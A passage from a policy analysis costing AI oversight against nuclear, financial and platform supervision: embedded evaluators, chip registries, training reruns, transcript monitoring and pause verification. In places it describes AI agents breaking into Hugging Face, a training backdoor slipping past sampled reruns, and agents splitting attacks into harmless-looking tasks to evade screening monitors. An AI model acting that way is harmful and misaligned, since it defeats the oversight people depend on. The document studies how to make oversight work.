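The regular budget covers inspections, but the department increasingly depends on donations to improve its methods and equipment, which is a sign of strain. Its priorities for outside support include replacing critical laboratory instruments and developing ways to inspect small modular and floating reactors. The IAEA as a whole had no regular funding for €159.4 million of its planned operational activities for 2026, an amount equal to more than a third of its regular budget. An inspectorate funded this way can keep up its number of visits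 for years while falling behind on new technology.

The results show no obvious decline. In 2024 the IAEA could give the full conclusion to a little over half of the countries with both agreements in force, about the same share as in the mid-2010s. But nobody knows how many violations it missed, and a country that doesn't cooperate can delay a conclusion however many inspectors are available. The record is consistent with inspection costs growing more slowly than the industry, but it doesn't rule out a slow loss of quality.

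The IAEA drew no conclusion for another 15 countries in 2024 because each still had a simplified legal agreement from an era when the agency asked less of countries with little or no nuclear material. The agency decided years ago that the old text was too weak to support a sound judgement. These countries could solve the problem by signing a new text, at almost no cost to the IAEA.

### Shut out of Iran

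Iran is a much more serious case of lost access. On 8 June 2026, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had been unable to enter any of the Iranian nuclear facilities hit by military attacks in June 2025. In February 2026 it stopped all field verification in the country because of the conflict. Inspectors returned to one site, the Bushehr power plant, shortly before that report.

The material inspectors couldn't check includes 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which they last verified before the attacks. A larger inspection budget would not have helped them find it, because they were already available but had no access.

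The IAEA also said that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", the unbroken record of where material is. After a long gap, inspectors have to work out what happened while they were away, and some of the evidence may be gone. Chips are far less conspicuous than enriched uranium and easier to move, so a gap of a few months at a data centre could do similar damage to an AI inspector's records.

### Inspectors who stay

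The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids most gaps in inspection by stationing resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two at each site. It has done this since the late 1970s. The inspectors watch maintenance, attend meetings and walk through the control room at odd hours. Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations requires the operator to give them the same unfettered access as its regular employees. It also forbids staff to tell one another that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

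The United States has a little over 50 nuclear power sites, so two inspectors at each would cost about $26 million a year at the NRC's figure of $238,000 per staff-year. The cost depends on the number of sites, and plants would not need more inspectors just because electricity prices doubled.

Inspectors stationed at a plant can miss its problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten about six inches into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had taken years, and the NRC had resident inspectors there throughout. The NRC had also let the plant postpone the shutdown during which workers found the hole.

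### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made promises that sounded like resident inspection. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed his company to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems. His pledge followed a July attack in which OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

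The inquiry into that attack shows how limited an inspection can be. Two people from METR and one from another nonprofit spent six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, and they acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's.

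If one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct, investigators have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing an example. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours. If the misconduct happened only once, they have to read nearly every transcript for the same chance.

Anthropic moved first, choosing Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

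The next dispute was about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

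On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted material.

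Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. Transluce will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four projects checks whether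 OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

The main complaint is about access to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until OpenAI fired him, called the new terms a quiet retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI answered that embedded assessment has no settled standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

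| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Federal law | Voluntary agreement | Voluntary agreement |
| Who selects the organisation | The government | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | At least two per plant | Six people | Six people |
| Contact with staff | Unrestricted | Like a colleague's, with some subjects excluded | Mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
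| Publication | Regulator publishes | METR publishes after narrow redactions | Apollo publishes after redactions |
| Who can order a halt | The regulator | Only Anthropic | Only OpenAI |

Anthropic's terms come fairly close to the nuclear rules on access, and OpenAI's fall well short of them. Neither company's evaluators have legal power, and either company could end its arrangement.

This kind of access can still reveal what a review of published documents would miss. In a separate project between August and October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took about two and a half full-time people and some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic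 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also compared the company's published risk report with a private version and other internal data, and found that the published one understated the acceleration.

However, outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That may be true, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, much as bank customers rely on examiners whose files they never see.

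Anthropic compared its scheme to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability.

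On-site inspection might be affordable as developers grow. The study of Federal Reserve supervisors estimated that a 1% increase in a bank's size raises the supervisory work it needs by about 0.6%. If the same were true of developers, one that now needs six evaluators would need about 24 after growing tenfold. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per employee, the annual cost would rise from $2.1 million to $8.4 million. The banking estimate may not apply to developers, because six evaluators may already be too few and a more capable model may produce problems that nobody knows how to look for.

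### How many data centres there are to inspect

Evaluators in a developer's offices can read its code and question its researchers, but the chips are in data centres elsewhere. Spending gives a rough estimate of the number of large AI data centres. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of about $730 billion in 2026. If 70% of that goes on AI data centres, and a gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion including the chips, it buys about 10 gigawatts. If the four companies built half as much in 2025 and a quarter as much in 2024, and all other owners, including Chinese ones, add another 50%, the world total is about 26 gigawatts.

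| Average size of a large site | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| 100 megawatts | about 260 |
| 250 megawatts | about 105 |
| 1,000 megawatts | about 26 |

A hundred sites is a reasonable estimate, but it could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Some of this year's money pays for buildings that will open later, which makes the estimate too high. A threshold of 20 megawatts, low enough to catch a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, would add many smaller sites.

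If two inspectors spent twelve randomly chosen weeks a year at each of 100 sites, their time would cost about $15 million at the NRC's hourly rate, excluding travel. Two resident inspectors at every site would cost about $48 million, or $70 million using the Institute for Progress's figure. As a rough check, the IAEA budgets an average of about €130,000 per facility or location for verification, which would be €13 million for 100 sites, though many of the places it visits are much smaller than a data centre.

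As the industry grows, the cost of inspection will depend on how many sites hold its chips. If capacity rose tenfold and sites stayed the same size, the industry would have 1,000 sites, and resident inspectors at the NRC's rate would cost $480 million a year. If each site became five times as large, the industry would have only 200, and inspectors would cost about $95 million a year as long as two people could still cover each site. Permanent meters and workload records could reduce the number of people needed at each site, provided that inspectors still came to check the equipment for tampering.

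## Continuous monitoring

Permanent meters and workload records keep collecting evidence after the inspectors leave, and their cost depends on what they record. A sensor network that detects one kind of event costs about the same however much the industry spends, while a system that stores every transaction costs more as transactions increase. Some agencies instead assign a standing team to each firm, so their costs rise with the number and complexity of the firms.

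### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions of any size, and its organisation, the CTBTO, runs a worldwide network to detect them. Seismometers detect tremors, underwater microphones and infrasound detectors pick up pressure waves, and air samplers collect radioactive particles and gases.

The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives a budget of $139.3 million for 2025 and a staff of 340. By mid-2025 the organisation had installed 301 of its planned 321 stations. Since 1997 it has had about $3.15 billion, of which $558 million was for installing and upgrading stations and roughly three fifths was for other verification work, such as running the stations and analysing their data.

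The CTBTO's costs depend on the size of the planet and on the smallest explosion it has to detect. It wouldn't need more seismometers even if every nuclear power company doubled its spending.

But sensors wear out, so even a fixed network needs money every year. According to the CTBTO (2026), member states agreed in late 2025 to hold its budget flat for 2026 and 2027, with no allowance for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, the 2027 budget will buy about 6% less than the 2025 one. The European Union's *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-ninth session* (2026) expresses concern about the effect on station upkeep. In 2024, stations were already delivering only 84% to 98% of the data they should have, depending on their type.

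The nearest equivalent for AI might be satellites that photograph the heat from large data centres. A satellite costs the same whether the buildings below it hold $1 billion or $100 billion of chips. However, a nuclear explosion is itself the violation, while nearly all data centres that give off heat are operating lawfully. The images can only show inspectors where to look, and inspectors still need permission to go there. The CTBTO has a similar problem, because it can't inspect a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, which requires nine more countries to ratify it.

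Satellite monitoring, like chip inspection, would cost more if a dangerous model needed fewer chips. If 1,000 chips were enough instead of 10,000, the satellites would have to pick out sites drawing about 2 megawatts instead of 20, a level that far more ordinary buildings reach.

### Recording every trade

American regulators monitor trading in US shares and options through the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which collects data on nearly all orders and the customers behind them so that officials can reconstruct a crash or trace a manipulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, ordered its creation in 2012. A company owned by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body runs it.

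In 2016 the SEC estimated that the central database would cost $55.8 million a year to operate. The first budget for 2025 was about $249 million. The SEC (2026) attributes the overrun largely to growth in trading, which raises the cost of storage, processing and message traffic. Yet the operator's figures, which the SEC quotes, show that volume and cost do not always move together in the short term.

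| Year | Events recorded | Cloud fees | Cost per million events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 109 trillion | $136 million | $1.25 |
| 2023 | 116 trillion | $128 million | $1.10 |
| 2024 | 154 trillion | $135 million | $0.88 |

The number of events grew by 41% while cloud fees stayed flat, because engineers cut the cost of handling each event by 30%. Keeping fees flat would be harder for AI if the activity to record grew as fast as developers' spending. Anthropic's compute bill more than quadrupled in a year, and to offset that much growth, the cost per event would have to fall by about 77% in the same year.

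More recent savings have come partly from requiring less of the system. The SEC relaxed requirements on how quickly the system must link the events in an order's life, how it reprocesses late records, what search tools it offers and how long it keeps data. It also ended the collection of customers' names, addresses and dates of birth, which should save $7 million to $9 million a year but means investigators must find out elsewhere who placed a suspicious order. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2026) comes to $147.0 million, including $77.5 million for cloud hosting. The total is 41% below the original 2025 budget but 2.6 times the 2016 estimate.

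The operator had drafted deeper cuts, worth $70 million to $90 million a year, but didn't submit them after industry groups objected that some of the changes would raise brokers' own compliance costs. A monitoring system can look cheaper simply because firms are doing more of the work.

### Supervisors assigned to a firm

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises 113 large banking groups through joint teams of its own staff and national supervisors. In 2025 the ECB spent €689.8 million on supervision, 1.3% more than in 2024, and it has capped its 2026 spending at €706.7 million. The large groups accounted for €659 million of the 2025 total, or about €5.8 million each. The ECB also collects fees from 1,904 smaller banks, which national authorities supervise. The ECB only oversees the authorities' work, at a cost of about €16,000 per bank.

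The ECB's *Total annual fees* page attributes the 2025 increase to stress tests held every two years, a new law on digital resilience, and investment in computer systems. None of these depends much on what the banks spent. The slow growth is partly a policy choice, though, because the ECB has committed to stabilising its costs. Its figures also leave out what national authorities pay their own supervisors.

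The European Commission has a smaller operation for supervising the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, a law on illegal content and other online harms. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) counts 24 such services at the end of 2025. Supervising them took the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff and cost €42.6 million, or €1.8 million per service. The Commission spent less than the €58.2 million it had expected because it hired staff later than planned and its other costs were lower.

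The platforms pay for this supervision through an annual fee, which rose from €45 million for 2024 to €58 million for 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Largest online platforms charged EUR58 million for EU digital rules supervision*), then fell to €54.8 million for 2026. Actual costs in 2024 were €45.8 million, according to the European Commission (2025). They fell slightly the following year, even though the Commission was adding staff. The Commission sent more than 80 requests for information in 2025 and opened four new formal proceedings. This kind of work probably depends more on the number of disputes than on the platforms' revenue.

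Supervising five frontier developers would cost about €29 million ($34 million) a year at the ECB's average for a large banking group. If the developers then grew tenfold and the Federal Reserve study's elasticity of 0.6 applied to them, the cost would rise to about $135 million a year. A standing team on this scale could follow a developer's incidents, attend its meetings and question its managers, but it couldn't review everything the developer's models do.

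### Registering chips

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and where it is. The earlier estimate of 26 gigawatts of AI capacity implies about 13 million chips worldwide, at 2 kilowatts each. If it cost $10 to register a chip and track its later moves, covering all of them would cost $130 million.

A chip registry would cost about 0.01 per cent of the cost of the chips and the data centres around them. Its cost would rise in proportion to the number of chips, so it would grow more slowly than industry spending if some of that spending went on better chips rather than more of them. But like an inspector's check of serial numbers, a registry can't show what a chip is computing.

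### Rerunning part of a training run

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. The developer would keep a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a sample of chips and check them against the record. They would then rerun short stretches of the training from one saved copy to see whether the declared data and settings produce the next one. The proposal also relies on tracking chips from the factory so that inspectors know which ones exist.

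Recomputing a fixed share of every run is expensive, and the cost grows in proportion to the developer's spending. Recomputing one per cent costs $100 million for a run that uses $10 billion of compute and $1 billion for a run that uses $100 billion.

Rerunning a fixed number of randomly chosen stretches of training should be cheaper. As with lists of chips, checking 59 gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching a developer that faked 5% of the record. But each stretch costs more to rerun as training clusters grow, because an hour on ten times as many chips costs ten times as much. The developer can shorten the stretches by saving the weights more often, but then it has to store more copies.

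Suppose a $10 billion run lasts 100 days and the developer saves a copy every t minutes. A minute of training costs about $69,000, so rerunning 59 stretches costs $4.1 million × t. If a copy takes up 20 terabytes and it costs $20 to keep a terabyte until the check is over, storage costs $57.6 million ÷ t. In millions of dollars, the total is:

Cost = 4.1t + 57.6 ÷ t

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, at a little under four minutes. The table shows the same calculation for a run ten times as expensive.

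| | $10 billion run | $100 billion run, same size of model | $100 billion run, model 3.2 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best interval between copies | 3.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Rerunning 59 stretches | $15 million | $49 million | $86 million |
| Storing the copies | $15 million | $49 million | $86 million |
| Total | $31 million | $97 million | $173 million |

The elasticity is 0.5 if the model stays the same size and 0.75 if it grows with the square root of spending, a common rule of thumb for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. With random sampling, the cost of monitoring therefore still rises with industry spending, but less than proportionally. The prices here are guesses, but different prices would change only the totals and not the elasticities, as long as they didn't depend on the size of the run.

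Sampling also misses small changes. The record in the first column has about 38,000 stretches. If the developer secretly trained the model to obey a hidden password during one of them, rerunning 59 stretches would miss that one 99.8% of the time. Even a run that matches its record perfectly may produce a dangerous model.

Even if the developer is honest, a rerun won't reproduce the saved weights exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a clever cheat might exploit. They also need the developer's weights and training data, which are among its most valuable secrets, so the rerun has to take place somewhere both sides trust.

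### Reading what agents do

Monitoring of training ends when the model is finished, but the model may only then start operating. Suppose Larch Systems releases agents that complete 100 million tasks a day. A person who takes ten minutes to read a task's record can read 48 in an eight-hour day, so reading every record would take about two million people.

The agency could instead read 100,000 randomly chosen records a day, with about 2,100 people. This would give a good estimate of how often common misbehaviour occurs, and the agency wouldn't need more staff if Larch's business grew. But if one agent hacked a hospital that day, the sample would have only a one in 1,000 chance of including its record.

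Another AI model could screen every task. At a tenth of a cent per task, this would cost $36.5 million a year. The bill would rise with usage, but perhaps fairly slowly, as CAT's cloud fees did, because the price of running a model of a given ability has been falling.

Reviewing false alarms may cost more than the screening itself. If the screening model wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000, people have to check 10,000 false alarms a day. That would take 208 reviewers, at about $50 million a year at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rate. If usage grew tenfold, Larch would need 2,080 reviewers unless the false-alarm rate fell to a tenth of its current level. If ten tasks a day are attacks and the model flags all of them, only one alert in 1,000 is genuine, and a reviewer might go weeks without seeing one.

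A reviewer may also see the alert too late, since an agent can break into a website in the time it takes someone to open the record. Preventing harm therefore means letting the screening model block tasks without waiting for a reviewer. In this example, the model would block 10,000 legitimate tasks every day. Larch could make the screening less sensitive to please its customers, but the model would then miss more attacks.

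Agents may also learn to avoid detection. An agent that divides an attack into twenty innocent-looking tasks might get past a screen that judges each task separately. To catch it, the screening model has to compare tasks with one another, which could make its cost rise much faster than usage. Comparing only tasks from the same account limits the cost, but an attacker can split the tasks among several accounts.

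### Making firms run it and pay for it

Supervised firms already pay for much of this monitoring. The ECB's fees cover the full cost of its supervision and amount to only 0.16% of the banks' administrative expenses and depreciation. Exchanges and brokers pay for CAT. In 2026, a reserve from their earlier payments will cover $131.9 million of its budget, and brokers will pay two thirds of the remaining $15.1 million, at a proposed rate of a ten-thousandth of a cent per share traded, according to the SEC. A per-share fee has the advantage that revenue rises with the trading that causes the cost.

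Firms sometimes challenge such fees in court. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down CAT's funding order, as Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail* reported. Platforms have eleven court cases under way over Digital Services Act fees, although all the platforms paid the latest fee on time.

Under that act, a provider's fee can't exceed 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the previous year, according to Euronews (2025), so a company that made a loss would owe nothing. AI developers often lose money while growing fast, but they would still owe a fee based on compute or revenue.

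The law could also make Larch run the monitoring itself. Larch already has the records, so nobody would need to copy its customers' confidential work to a government computer. The agency would then only have to check that the monitoring works, which it could do by secretly planting 300 fake attacks among Larch's tasks and counting how many Larch reports. If Larch reports all 300, the agency can be about 95% confident that the system misses fewer than 1% of attacks of that kind. The test costs the same whether Larch's agents complete 100 million tasks a day or a billion.

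The agency gives up its independent view. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones, which Larch might learn to recognise, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests. Larch also has to pay reviewers for every alert, so it has a reason to make the screening less sensitive wherever the agency isn't testing it. The agency would need inventive staff to keep devising new attacks, but it wouldn't need more staff each time usage doubled.

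### How long a pause can last

When two rival governments agree to pause AI development, each has to decide whether the monitoring is worth its share of the cost. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this decision. A proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 motivated the paper. Under the proposal, inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in audited data centres.

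In Gan's model, one country is six months behind the leader. If the leader stops and the follower doesn't, the follower takes 12 months to catch up. At first, about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas, but it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes.

If both countries stop, the gap stays the same, but they keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months in the model, so after two years each country has 16 times as much. A follower that secretly restarts then needs only 5.7 months to reach the point where the leader stopped. The leader has to discover the breach and respond within that time.

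Each country values a pause that both respect at 2.5, before the cost of monitoring, and a race at 1.0. A secret advance is worth 3.2 to a country that cheats if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries are back in the race.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, meaning the average number of times a month that it would expose an ongoing breach, and let w be the number of months available to respond. A cheat stays hidden long enough with probability e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if:

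3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This simplifies to mw ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5), or about 0.383. When the response time halves, the intensity of monitoring has to double.

The countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. It costs each of them 27 × m, and the pause is worth only 1.5 more than the race, so they will accept an m of at most 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. Under both conditions, the pause holds only if the response time is at least 6.89 months.

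| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value falls below 1.0, the value of racing, after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause can hold for 31.8 months. Only 4.2 of the planned 36 months then remain, which is less time than a cheat would need to catch up, so the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries would need 13.8 months to respond, which is more time than they have even on the first day.

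Over the first two years, the monitoring needed roughly doubles while compute grows 16-fold, an elasticity of about 0.27. But Gan assumes that a given chance of exposing a breach costs the same however many chips there are. If that cost rose in proportion to compute, as it would if inspectors always recomputed a fixed share of training, the elasticity would be about 1.27. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the pause would then fail after about four months.

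The dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the outcome values and the cost of monitoring for illustration and took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The model also assumes that findings are always true and public, that the leader can restart immediately, and that the time to respond to a breach by the leader stays at 12 months. It treats being overtaken as decisive, although in the same calibration a leader that waited the full 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

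Small changes in these assumptions can shorten or lengthen the pause by months. It holds for 10.9 months instead of 18.9 if either restarting takes two months or compute doubles every three months rather than every six. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months, so the pause couldn't begin unless monitoring became cheaper. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the pause becomes more valuable and lasts 25.5 months.

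Gan's standard for sufficient monitoring is also weak. Monitoring that meets it makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. Reducing that to 5% at the start of the pause would require a monitoring level m of about 0.25, which would cost each country 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the pause.

A government that feared even one successful breach would therefore need much cheaper monitoring or more time to respond. Limiting the number of chips each side adds would give it more time, because the response time in Gan's model shrinks only because compute keeps growing. Gan treats that growth as given, but counting new chips is probably cheaper than finding out what existing ones are doing.

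## Independent frontier research

Meters, logs and inspectors can detect only the dangers that somebody knows how to recognise. If Larch Systems found a way to train a dangerous model on a tenth of the usual chips, the thresholds in the agency's monitoring system would be too high, and nobody outside Larch would know. American planners faced a similar problem with the atomic bomb and concluded that inspectors would need their own laboratories and reactors.

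### The argument of 1946

In January 1946 a US State Department committee appointed five consultants to work out how an international agency could stop countries from building atomic bombs. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) explained that they had first tried to make an inspection system work, but came to agree unanimously that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. The document is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the chairmen of the committee and the consultants.

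One of the consultants' arguments was that an inspector can't search for a factory that works on a principle he has never heard of, and a country that plans to cheat will hide the discoveries that would help him. The agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone who might evade it. The consultants thought its staff could stay that well informed only by doing the work themselves. They wanted the agency to mine uranium, design and run reactors, and even do research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn when something that had seemed safe became dangerous.

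Later events support the consultants on this point. The uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were enormous and used a great deal of power, but the consultants warned that no law of nature required this. Gas centrifuges later did the same job in much smaller buildings with a small fraction of the electricity. In 1962 the United States exploded a device made from reactor-grade plutonium, which many people had assumed was unsuitable for weapons. An agency that employed only inspectors could not have found that out for itself.

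The consultants also doubted that good scientists would work as inspectors. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would cost about $71 million a year at the NRC's current rate. The inspectors would spend their days checking accounts and looking for signs of bad faith, with what Barnard and colleagues called "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". An agency that also developed reactors could offer scientists a career in a growing field. Its engineers could inspect a power station while advising the people who ran it, and would probably notice more than a visiting auditor.

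Ownership would also make cheating easier to spot. If only the agency may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to find out what its output is for. They would have to if any country could mine uranium for peaceful use.

This last advantage requires a monopoly, which makes the plan hard to copy for AI. An agency that trained frontier models alongside Anthropic and OpenAI might learn as much as they do, but other companies' training runs would still be lawful, and inspectors would still have to work out whether they were dangerous. The argument about knowledge doesn't depend on a monopoly, and it may be stronger for AI than it was for nuclear energy, because developers know things about their newest models that no government does.

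### The agency that governments built instead

The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, adding penalties that no great power could veto. In *History of the IAEA*, Fischer judges that this version would have given an international body more power than Stalin, or the rulers of many other countries, would ever have accepted. The Soviet Union wanted countries to destroy their bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. In 1947 it proposed a system of reports and inspections much like the one most countries accepted twenty years later, but the United States and its allies rejected the proposal as inadequate.

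President Eisenhower tried again in 1953 with a smaller plan. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful use. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and the United Kingdom 20. Even this plan achieved little, largely because many members of Congress preferred to supply other countries directly, so that the United States could decide who received its material. By the end of 1959 the United States had agreements with 42 countries.

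The IAEA, which opened in 1957, therefore had few materials to manage. According to Strong's *Eisenhower Arms Control*, the agency inspected nuclear projects that countries had arranged between themselves, and did not become the main owner and operator of reactors in poorer countries. Its statute allows it to promote research only for peaceful purposes, so it has never had the explosives laboratory that the consultants wanted.

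The IAEA's design thus reflects what the great powers would accept in the 1950s, although nobody had refuted the 1946 argument. The agency's record, especially in Iraq, is better evidence than its design of whether inspectors can manage without doing their own research.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year. The IAEA Bulletin (1992) says that the declared facilities they saw took up little more than a quarter of the site. Other buildings there housed research for a vast programme to enrich uranium with electromagnets. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, the discovery of this programme was the biggest shock of the post-war inspections.

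The United States had used electromagnetic enrichment at Oak Ridge during the Second World War and then largely abandoned it because it was inefficient. An IAEA with its own enrichment laboratory would have known the method well, but its inspectors would still have needed a right to enter the other buildings. Better research might at most have made them more suspicious of those buildings. The additional protocol later widened inspectors' right of access, and PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* traces the protocol to events in North Korea and South Africa as well as Iraq.

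Once inspectors could enter the buildings, they needed specialist knowledge. The post-war teams in Iraq included experts in weapons design and enrichment, nominated by the five nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA had gone without a weapons laboratory for more than thirty years because it could borrow experts from governments that had such laboratories. An AI agency would have fewer places to borrow from, because most people who have trained a frontier model work for the companies it would oversee.

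### Research that needs no model

The cheapest independent research is on how companies and governments behave. *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* (Wallsten, 2026) proposes an institute with about 14 resident scholars and a budget of roughly $12 million a year. Its model is the RAND Corporation, where researchers developed much of the theory of nuclear deterrence in the 1950s. They needed to know how destructive the bombs were and how fast they could arrive, but they could do the work without any nuclear material.

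Wallsten's institute would study when competition between developers makes AI safer, whether partial verification can support a treaty, and which regulations do more harm than good. It would likewise need no proprietary models, training data or computing clusters. Its research wouldn't become more expensive when Anthropic buys more chips, so the elasticity of its cost with respect to industry spending is close to zero.

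He also wants an endowment that the donor can't take back, so nobody can punish the institute for an unwelcome finding. If the institute spent 4% of it each year, it would need to start with $300 million. That is a large sum for a think tank but less than five days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

Some of the work on Wallsten's list would probably require more access than he allows. He wants the scholars to assess every year whether companies' safety frameworks really constrain them, and to establish the facts after an incident. Published documents won't always be enough, as METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private risk reports showed. The five consultants of 1946 wrote their report in about seven weeks, but they had unlimited access to the facts and visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos first.

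### Experiments on a developer's model

Research on a model's behaviour costs more, though how much depends on the question. Suppose the agency's scientists want to know whether Larch 4 behaves differently when it recognises a test. They write 10,000 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If the model reads and writes 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per task, the experiment uses a billion tokens. At $10 per million, that costs $10,000. Two researchers would cost about $350,000 for six months, so computing would be about 3% of the total.

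If the scientists find a difference, the most direct way to learn what caused it is to repeat part of Larch 4's training several times, changing one ingredient each time. If that part costs $50 million, five versions cost $250 million, and the price rises whenever Larch spends more on training. The scientists could run the experiment on a model a hundredth of the size for perhaps $2.5 million, but a model that small might not recognise tests.

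The elasticity of this kind of research could therefore range from near zero, for observing a finished model's behavior, to about 1, for retraining it. An agency can keep its costs down by observing large models and retraining small ones, as long as some findings from the small ones also hold for the large ones.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) makes the less hopeful assumption that what researchers learn about safety depends on their share of compute rather than the amount. A safety laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would then learn less each year as developers bought more. In the model, a developer initially gives 5% of its compute to safety research, 50% to making models more capable and 45% to customers. Five per cent of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill, at its average rate over the first nine months of 2026, would be about $1.25 billion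 a year, 14 times AISI's whole budget.

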